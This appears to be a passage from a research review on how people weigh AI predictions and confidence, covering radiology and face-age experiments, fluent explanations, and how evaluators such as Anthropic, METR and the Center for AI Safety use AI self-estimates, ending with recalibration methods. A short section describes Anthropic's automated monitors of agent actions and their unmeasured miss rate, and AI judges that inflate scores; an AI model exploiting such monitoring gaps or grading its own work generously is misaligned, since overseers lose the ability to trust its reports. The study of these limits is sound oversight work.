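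The radiologists had some reason to think well of the system, because before starting they read about its performance relative to radiologists and saw its predictions for 50 example X-rays. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice. Outright distrust is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of them, but a radiologist can consider a system accurate without realising that it is more accurate than she is.

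Ignorance of where the predictions came from can't explain the double counting. The radiologists had to pass a test before they began, and one question checked whether they knew that the system used only the X-ray. They may still not have known how much to discount its prediction for that reason, since this requires knowing what it usually predicts for similar images.

Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but their results did not differ significantly from those of the others.

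### Differences between radiologists

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 describe the group. Individual radiologists' weights varied, even after the researchers corrected for sampling error. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI predictions, but that figure alone doesn't show real differences between them, because about half would improve by chance even if the predictions had no effect on anyone.

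Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from the same 227 radiologists to look for traits that predict who benefits from AI, so the paper isn't an independent test of the main results. He measured each radiologist's accuracy without AI and the gap between their average confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from AI, by about 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation. Among those with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more, by about 0.7 points.

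It makes sense that a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong would be better at choosing when to follow the AI system. But the result is only a correlation, and it was not statistically significant under some other measures of calibration. Yu and colleagues (2024), who studied 140 of these radiologists, had found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who benefited from it.

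In Martin's analysis of 15 findings, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. He measured accuracy as yes-or-no agreement with the specialists, which can mislead when most findings are rare. Thirteen of the findings were present in about 4% of cases on average, so someone who always answered "absent" would score about 96% on them.

### Radiologists at work

Experts may give an AI system more weight as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their US hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases in which the tool flagged a clot, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

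This decline could mean that the radiologists learned to trust a good tool, or that they became less careful with it. A rejection rate can't show which explanation is right without an independent record of which flags were correct. If 12% of the flags were false alarms, rejecting exactly those would be ideal. The overall figures offer little guidance, as patient mortality did not change while scans rose by 16%.

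Some of the radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted almost all of them. Unless their cases were very different, they can't all have been giving the tool the right weight.

In the opposite kind of disagreement, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots by then.

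Both tools do a narrow job, and the radiologists could examine the same image themselves. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. A language model can give reasons along with its estimate, and people may discount advice less when they know the reasons for it. But the reasons could also make double counting worse if they repeat evidence the expert has already considered.

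## When do people give an AI system's word too much weight?

People are most likely to trust an AI system too much when they know little about the subject and have to judge an answer by how sure it sounds. The evidence also suggests that the weight a person gives to AI varies with the situation. In the largest experiment covered here, the same participants changed their beliefs a lot when an AI recommendation contradicted a strong opinion, and hardly at all when it agreed with them.

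### Fluent explanations

Chatbots usually answer in prose without giving a probability, so users have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its output probabilities, which the participants never saw.

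The table compares the models' confidence with the participants' estimates. Calibration error is the expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanation | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Calibration error | 14 | 17 | 11 |
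| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small) | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On the exam questions, people erred mainly by rating the answers too highly. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, although the models' internal probabilities did so fairly well. The models' ordinary explanations did not convey that information.

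The choice of questions may partly explain why people overrated the model. The researchers picked questions spread across the range of model confidence, so hard ones were unusually common. The trivia model answered 63% of the selected questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who knew how accurate it usually was would have expected too much of it here. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

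A second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers prompted each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. People also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help them judge the answers, since the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

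The last column of the table comes from the same experiment. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when that confidence was low. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high that worked best on these data, which probably inflates the result. But for GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

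People can overrate an AI system's answer without giving it too much weight. Participants also had to answer the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They would have done better to follow the model even more often, because they knew so little themselves. Inflated confidence in the model is harmful when a person has a better option, such as looking the answer up or running another test, and doesn't take it.

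### Misleading percentages

The confidence an AI system states can lead people to give its answers too much or too little weight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Each participant answered, saw an AI suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time for everyone, but the average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

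People relied on the percentages the system gave, adopting its advice 40% of the time when it was underconfident, 57% when it was calibrated and 70% when it was overconfident. They adopted more wrong advice from the overconfident system and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated system, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one, so the miscalibrated percentages reduced the benefit of the advice but didn't eliminate it.

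Only 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident group correctly identified how the confidence was off, and most participants thought it was about right. Someone who took coding agents' scores literally would make the same mistakes, trusting GPT-5.6 Sol too much and Claude Opus 5 too little.

Evaluators shouldn't necessarily hide an AI system's confidence percentages. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the system's confidence relied less on its wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestions. They also rejected more correct suggestions, perhaps because the number reminded them that the system could be wrong. Comparing their own confidence with the system's can mislead people if either is badly calibrated. In the study, people whose confidence in their own answers was badly calibrated relied on the system wrongly more often, whether or not its confidence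 matched its correctness.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists first framed the question as whether people like or dislike algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

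The 2025 meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* tried to reconcile evidence that people are averse to AI with evidence that they favor it. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need tailoring to the individual, as in forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions must hold, and that people otherwise prefer a human.

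Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer studies with 76,142 participants and found that, on average, consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their responses varied with the field and with the term the researchers used for the AI.

These averages are weak evidence of whether people give AI the right weight. People can prefer a human adviser and still give an AI system's advice the weight it deserves, and people who like AI may still stick too closely to their own first estimates. To find weighting errors, researchers have to record what people believed before and after the advice and compare the change with how good the advice was.

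### When a recommendation contradicts a strong belief

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recorded people's estimates before and after they saw an AI's recommendation. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces each. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. A $6 bonus depended on the accuracy of one estimate, picked at random from all of a participant's first and final ones. After dropping the few rounds that ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of estimates.

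On average, participants made too little use of the AI. They were right 62% of the time before the recommendation and 66% after it, counting a belief above 50% as a judgement of "over 21". The AI was right 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better by copying it on every photograph. They left their belief unchanged in 79% of rounds, and 32 of the 377 participants never changed it.

The size of the change depended heavily on the starting belief:

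- When participants put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI recommendation was "over", their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.
- When they put it at 90% or more and the recommendation was "under", it fell from 97.6% to 77.6%.
- When their belief was within ten points of 50% and the recommendation contradicted it, they moved by about 8 points.
- When they put it at 90% or more and the recommendation was "over", they moved by less than 1 point.

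The recommendation "over" appeared for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If it was independent of what the participant had seen in the face, then by Bayes' rule it should have moved a belief of 2.5% to only 7%, and a belief of 45% to 69%. Participants therefore moved about seven times the correct distance from 2.5%, and only a third of the correct distance from 45%.

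Whether the large moves were mistakes depends on how accurate the first beliefs were. The median participant's first beliefs had a Brier score of 0.267, so at least half of the participants would have done better by answering 50% to every photograph. This suggests that many of the extreme beliefs were far too extreme, so it was often sensible to move away from them when a more accurate source disagreed. An evaluator whose 2.5% came from a long series of failed tests would not have this reason to move so far.

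The assumption that participants' errors were independent of the AI's also matters. Participants and the AI looked at the same photographs and agreed 62.5% of the time, compared with about 56% if their errors had been unrelated. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this assumption, almost any change of belief could be correct for some pattern of shared evidence, as long as the person didn't start out completely certain.

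Kovach and colleagues measured the weight each participant gave the AI as the fraction of the distance they moved from their first belief to its recommendation when the two conflicted. The average was 0.34. In a survey after the last round, participants rated the AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own first beliefs. They had given the AI about 0.07 more weight for each additional 20 points of believed accuracy, and about 0.06 less for each additional 20 points of self-confidence. These are correlations, and because the survey came last, people who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to match their choices.

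A randomised comparison gives less support to the idea that people give an AI more weight because they believe it is accurate. The researchers told 188 participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it was right for people over and under 21. They gave the other 189 no information about its accuracy. The two groups changed their beliefs in much the same way. The estimated effect of the information on the weight participants gave the AI was slightly negative, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.03.

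However, the information barely changed how accurate people thought the AI was. At the end, those who had received it put the AI's overall accuracy at 68%, and the others put it at 67%. The comparison shows that stating a system's accuracy may achieve little, but it doesn't show what would happen if people absorbed the figure.

### Why the log-odds model fitted poorly

Kovach and colleagues tested the two-weight model that Agarwal and colleagues had used for radiologists, adding a constant for any general lean towards "over 21". The best-fitting weights were 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the person's own belief, so the AI got 65% as much weight. This again looks like automation neglect, though milder than in the main radiology estimate.

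But the model doesn't match how participants changed their estimates. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds changes a probability most near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. When the AI contradicted participants, they changed their estimates more if they had started near 0% or 100% than if they had started near 50%. The model also predicts some change for nearly every starting belief, but on average participants didn't move when they started above about 62% and the AI recommended "over", or when they started below about 31% and it recommended "under".

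The contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, instead moves the belief a fixed share of the way to a target. After "over", the best fit was

new belief = 0.70 × old belief + 0.30 × 85%.

A belief far from the target has further to travel, so it changes more. Weighted inertial updating goes one step further and treats the recommendation as a claim about which side of 50% the belief should be on. A person who is already on that side doesn't move. Otherwise she goes part of the way to 50%:

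new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 50%.

The next table applies the fitted rules to four starting beliefs.

| Belief before | Recommendation | Average belief after | Bayes' rule, if independent | Log-odds model | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | Over | about 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 97.5% | Over | within 1 point of 97.5% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 97.5% |
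| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 71% |

The researchers fitted the models to 70% of the data and predicted the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Both alternatives beat the log-odds model in every split. They captured about 91% of the predictable variation in people's final beliefs, compared with 42% for the log-odds model. Flexibility can't explain the success of inertial updating, because that model has one adjustable number and the log-odds model has three. Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped develop inertial updating, so a test by other researchers would be welcome, but they had registered this method of comparison in advance.

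Participants did not all follow the average pattern. The log-odds model was the best fit for 38% of them, more than either of the other two models. The result may also depend on the form of the advice. "More likely over 21" gives a side but not a strength, which suits rules based on sides and targets, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities. Still, when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data, they found signs that confident AI predictions also moved radiologists most when those predictions contradicted an extreme first reading.

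Inertial updating would lead an evaluator to make a different error from the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Suppose that after running her tests, she estimates a 5% chance that a patch is correct, and the agent's claim of success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She should raise her estimate to 7%, but under the fitted rule she would raise it to 30%.

The reanalysis also covered data from an experiment that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. Participants received identical advice, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI system. They changed their beliefs in similar ways under both labels, which suggests that the reaction to contradiction isn't specific to AI advice.

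### AI predictions, first impressions and other people

Evaluators often hear from colleagues as well as from the AI system. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* uses an earlier experiment on fake news to estimate how much weight people give each source. Eleven people in turn judged whether a news story was real. Each made a first judgement, saw what earlier participants had decided, and gave a final answer. Some groups saw an AI prediction before the first judgement, and others saw it afterwards.

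When the AI prediction came after their own impression, people gave it 0.49 times as much weight as that impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). That was still as much weight as they gave to 3.5 judgements by other participants, and the figure rose to 6.1 when the AI prediction came first.

All these weights are low given this AI's accuracy. It was right 75% of the time, while people's unaided impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, so one AI prediction was worth about 18 impressions. That number depends heavily on how far above chance people were. If they had been right 55% of the time, it would be between 5 and 6, still far more than a half.

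About 20% of participants gave the AI prediction at least as much weight as their own impression. The researchers describe this group as overweighting the AI, but the impressions were so poor that each of these people was probably right to favour it. The harm is to people who come later, because if early participants simply copy the AI, their matching judgements look like independent agreement but contain only one piece of evidence. The same thing happens when three colleagues approve a patch after reading an AI agent's own summary of it.

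In a simulation, a crowd of people who were right 70% of the time on their own saw predictions from an AI system that was right only 55% of the time. When they treated the predictions as weak evidence, the crowd settled on the truth in about 77% of runs. When they believed the system was more accurate than they were, everyone copied it and the figure fell to 55%.

### What decides the direction of the error?

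The radiologists were experts who could read the X-ray themselves and received the AI's predictions as numbers, while the people who overrated GPT-3.5 were mostly novices reading prose. Any of these differences could explain why the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the novices expected too much of it, so comparing the two groups can't show which ones mattered. Researchers have tested some of these factors separately.

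The fake-news experiment comes closest to testing whether forming one's own view first helps, because it varied when the AI prediction appeared. The prediction had more influence when it came first. But this comparison measures the prediction's weight against other people's judgements, because a first impression formed after seeing the prediction already reflects it. The result shows that timing matters, but not that forming a view first makes people go from giving the prediction too much weight to giving it too little. Conlon and colleagues found that people discounted a human partner's draws in either order.

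No study here gave experts and novices the same cases with the same AI system, so the effect of expertise remains untested. Steyvers and colleagues did compare participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it below. With GPT-3.5, the two groups had almost the same calibration error (29 points), and their AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.58 didn't differ reliably. Participants who felt more knowledgeable were no better at judging the model, but most participants lacked specialist knowledge.

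Researchers have tested the form of the estimate more directly. When they randomly varied an answer's wording and length, or the percentages it stated, people's belief in the answer changed. A comparison of the same confidence expressed as a number and in fluent prose is still missing. Without it, one can't say that numbers protect people from overtrust, and the city-photo experiment shows that wrong numbers mislead people too.

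Researchers have tested the effect of knowing the system's track record most directly, with mixed results. Giving people the overall accuracy figure made no detectable difference in the face experiment. In a second experiment with the city photographs, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem, and those with an overconfident system adopted less wrong advice. But they also trusted its answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones, so their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Because the two experiments ran separately, chance differences between the participants may account for some of the change.

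## What do AI evaluators do with a system's own estimates?

AI evaluators have no common rule for using an AI system's estimates. Some check a sample against human figures and then rely on the rest. Others treat the estimates as an upper limit, publish them next to other evidence, or replace them with their own measurements. Few published cases give enough detail to compare the estimate, the check and the final use, and most of those come from Anthropic and METR. In some of these cases, one AI system judged another's work rather than its own.

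### Checking a sample and then relying on the estimates

For its study of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic needed to know whether Claude could estimate how long a task would take a person. It first tested whether the estimates were stable by rewording the question and comparing the answers on 1,800 conversations. Estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording.

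A second test compared estimates with recorded times. Anthropic took 1,000 tasks from JIRA, a program software teams use to track their work, along with the developers' own estimate and logged time for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with logged time | Correlation on a log scale |
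|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. This is fair for rank correlation, which measures whether longer tasks got longer estimates. The gap is wider on the log scale, where the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in task length and Claude's for 21%. Knowing Claude's estimate for a single task would reduce the uncertainty about the logarithm of the task's length by only about 11%.

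Neither correlation would change if Claude doubled all its estimates, so the correlations measure something close to discrimination. The average time saving depends on calibration, and Anthropic found that Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall.

Claude's overestimates for short tasks and underestimates for long ones don't prove that it is biased, because any estimator with little information should stay near the middle. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour and half take nine, and the estimator can't tell which is which from the descriptions. Five hours is then a sensible estimate for every task. It is too high for the short tasks and too low for the long ones, but right on average. Claude's general tendency to overestimate matters more for Anthropic's result, because overestimating how long tasks take without AI makes the estimated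 time saving too large.

The estimated saving also depends on the time people spent with AI, which the JIRA test did not cover. Claude estimated that time from the transcript, which doesn't show what users did after they left the conversation. If a task needs 90 minutes without AI, a saving of 80%, the average in the study, leaves 18 minutes. If the user spent another 20 minutes checking the answer, the saving would be 58%. Anthropic cites randomised trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one that found a loss. It suggests that unseen work or the older models in those trials may explain the difference.

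Anthropic then calculated an effect on the whole economy, taking Claude's estimates at face value and not adjusting them for the trial results. It found that if everyone in the United States adopted current AI systems within ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year. The gain on each task is ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI), which is 1.61 for a saving of 80% and 0.51 for a saving of 40%. If the saving on every task were 40% instead of 80%, the result would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks real-world data to validate Claude's estimates and calls the result an exercise, not a prediction.

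Anthropic later lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks that Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Also accounting for the parts of a job that AI can't speed up lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

Claude also estimated the success rates for this correction, by reading transcripts. For requests that came through other companies' software, it rated about 60% of tasks under one hour as successful and about 45% of those over five hours. Anthropic notes that success also falls with task length on well-known benchmarks. This suggests that Claude can tell harder tasks from easier ones, but it doesn't show that the 60% figure is accurate. The correction is better than assuming that every task succeeds, but the estimate and the adjustment both come from the same AI system.

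### Treating an estimate as an upper limit

METR was more cautious in its study of how much time coding agents save. It used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 while working with Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR told it to count failed and abandoned work as zero.

The human check covered 34 transcripts. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own sessions, and one used the resulting code changes and task descriptions to estimate times for eight others. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale.

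METR compares this with the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic compared developers' estimates with logged times, whereas METR compared GPT-5's estimates with other estimates. If GPT-5 and the staff misjudge the same kinds of task in the same way, that raises the correlation without making the estimates more accurate. The sample is also small. Even if all 34 estimates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.91.

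An error of a factor of two or three matters a lot for one person's result. If GPT-5 estimates that a job takes six hours and the developer spent one, the time saving factor is six. With a human estimate, the factor might well be two or three. METR therefore claims only that the method can distinguish a factor of 1 from 10 or 100.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR calls each of these a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made that person, for several reasons:

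- GPT-5's estimate was higher than the human one in most of the 34 cases. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining.
- Staff usually do work they specialise in, so they would have needed less time than a typical engineer.
- One staff member would not have made 3.5 of eight code changes without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.
- People use Claude Code for only part of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

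The limit is "soft" because someone could gain even more from AI in work that the transcripts don't cover.

Over a few days, METR also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made their work. All their answers were below the method's central estimate, and most were below its 90% interval. This supports the claim that the estimates are too high, although the answers are also guesses.

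An evaluator who knows the direction of a system's errors but not their size can treat its estimate as a limit. An upper limit is informative when it is low. A factor of 1.5 makes it unlikely that AI doubled a person's output, whereas a factor of 13 rules out almost nothing realistic. If Claude shares GPT-5's tendency to assume success, the success rates behind Anthropic's revised forecast are too high, and so is the forecast.

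METR's own measurements may err in the other direction. Developers in its 2025 randomised trial worked on one issue at a time, so the trial could have missed some of the benefit of parallel work. In the transcripts, the person with the largest time saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. But the extra tasks that people complete by running agents in parallel may be worth less, so METR doesn't treat the larger time-saving factor as proof of a larger gain. It proposes checking whether estimates from transcripts predict the result of a trial.

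### Claude's ratings of its share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies.

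The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic rated 26% of the work as AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

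Mint's account of the method doesn't mention any human ratings to compare with the system's own estimates. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The February index was too low for the rater to have often mistaken lower-level work for AL4 that month. Mistaking 5% of that work for AL4 would have produced an index of about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. Such mistakes may have become more common by August, because AL3 work is easier to mistake for AL4 than work that people did largely by hand. If Claude actually led 10% of the work and another 80% was at AL3, mistaking one AL3 task in five for AL4 would produce an index of 26%. Having people rate a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings would show whether this is happening.

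Some commentators already treat the ratings as measurements. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the rater's errors grew between February and August, the extrapolation would also project that growth forward.

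Anthropic also relies on automated judgement to monitor its agents. According to Mint, one monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. To find out how many problems the monitors miss, people would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

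Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, access its data, and monitor measures such as the index.

### Publishing self-reports next to other evidence

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators had unusually broad access to Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The summary of their evidence that thezvi reproduces includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, code output, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but no estimates by Claude of its own contribution.

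METR based its main figure on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which suggests that METR allowed for errors other than chance.

Staff surveys about the benefit of AI have much the same problem as a system's own estimates. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that one such survey provided little evidence, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to these questions.

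The November assessment reported staff estimates alongside the benchmark result. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but that the self-reports were hard to interpret.

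The 12 and the 1.9 don't necessarily conflict, because the 12 concerns people's own work and the 1.9 concerns the whole company's progress. Comparing them requires an assumption about how much faster staff must work to double that progress, and researchers disagree widely about this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a speed-up of about 5 would be enough. It also quotes Anthropic's view that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed, and Redwood takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40. A true factor of 12 would imply that progress had more than doubled under Redwood's assumption, but much less than doubled under Anthropic's. The benchmark result therefore can't show whether the staff exaggerate.

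METR also disagreed with Anthropic's own assessment of its models on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't retrace how METR weighed all its evidence on the company's acceleration because, at Anthropic's request, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

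### Setting the estimate aside

Evaluators can also test an AI system's judgement and decide not to use it. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested whether AI judges could replace the human evaluators for its Remote Labor Index, and decided against it. The index consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The evaluators judge whether an AI system's work on each project is at least as good as a professional's.

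The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's, so the AI judge would have reported roughly 18% and 21%. It ranked the models correctly, but the Center for AI Safety kept its human evaluators because it wanted to know how much of the work a client would accept.

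In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, an evaluator has to open the model in the right software and inspect its geometry. Current AI systems are especially bad at operating such software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults as the system that did the work.

The AI judge might still be useful to evaluators who only want to know which of two models is better. Dividing its scores by 2.5 or 3 would also have come close to the human results for these two models. But a newer model that produced more convincing pictures would need a larger correction, and evaluators wouldn't know how large without human grading.

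In programming and mathematics, where hidden tests or a proof checker determine the score, evaluators often set aside the agent's estimate and lose little by doing so. They lose more when each measurement takes a lot of effort, as in the freelance projects, where a person has to examine every piece of work.

### What weights do evaluators actually use?

No published experiment appears to measure how much weight professional AI evaluators give to a system's own estimates. The cases above allow only rough inferences. Anthropic's first productivity calculation gave Claude's time estimates a weight of 1, and the Center for AI Safety gives its AI judge a weight of 0 in the scores it publishes. METR's upper limit doesn't correspond to a weight, because METR gave no final figure for how much its staff gained.

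These choices may also be weak evidence about everyday practice. Each organisation had time to test the estimates and knew that outsiders would read the results. An engineer with ten minutes to accept or reject an agent's patch may behave differently. She might neglect the agent's estimate, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis did with AI predictions, or be persuaded by a confident summary.

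Researchers could test this with the method used in the advice experiments. They would ask professional evaluators how likely a patch is to be correct, show them the agent's estimate, and then ask again. The agent's record on similar patches would show how much each evaluator should have revised their answer.

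## How can an AI system's estimates be better calibrated?

An evaluator can correct an AI system's estimates by replacing each stated confidence with the past success rate of answers given with that confidence. This takes little effort and can remove most of the overconfidence, but it doesn't make the system better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training can improve both calibration and this ability, although researchers have shown this mainly in small models. The gains usually shrink when the tasks change.

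### Recalibration curves

In the patch example, the agent gave 100 patches a 90% chance of being correct, and 60 of them were. Suppose it gave the other 100 a 70% chance, and 40 were correct. The evaluator now knows how often patches with 90% and 70% estimates are correct, but the agent might give the next patch an 80% chance. To interpret that, she needs a curve that covers every possible estimate.

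A common choice is a straight line on the log-odds scale, the linear-in-log-odds form:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The constant a moves all the estimates up or down, and the slope b stretches or shrinks the differences between them. The agent's 90% and 70% have log-odds of 2.197 and 0.847, while the actual success rates of 60% and 40% have log-odds of 0.405 and −0.405. The line through these two points has

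b = (0.405 + 0.405) / (2.197 − 0.847) = 0.60

a = 0.405 − 0.60 × 2.197 = −0.91.

An estimate of 80% has log-odds of 1.386. The line converts this to log-odds of −0.08, which is a probability of 48%. It also converts 50% to 29% and 99% to 86%.

Real records contain many different estimates, and no straight line will pass through all the success rates, so the evaluator picks the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Statisticians call this logistic regression, and machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling.

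Even 200 patches leave some uncertainty. If a straight line is the right shape, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected value of an 80% estimate runs from about 41% to 55%. The interval for a 99% estimate is wider, from 63% to 96%, because the agent had never given such a high estimate before.

The curve can't improve discrimination. As long as b is positive, it keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. If a good patch and a bad patch both had 90%, they will both get 60%. If the agent's estimates contained no information, b would be close to zero and every patch would get the agent's usual success rate.

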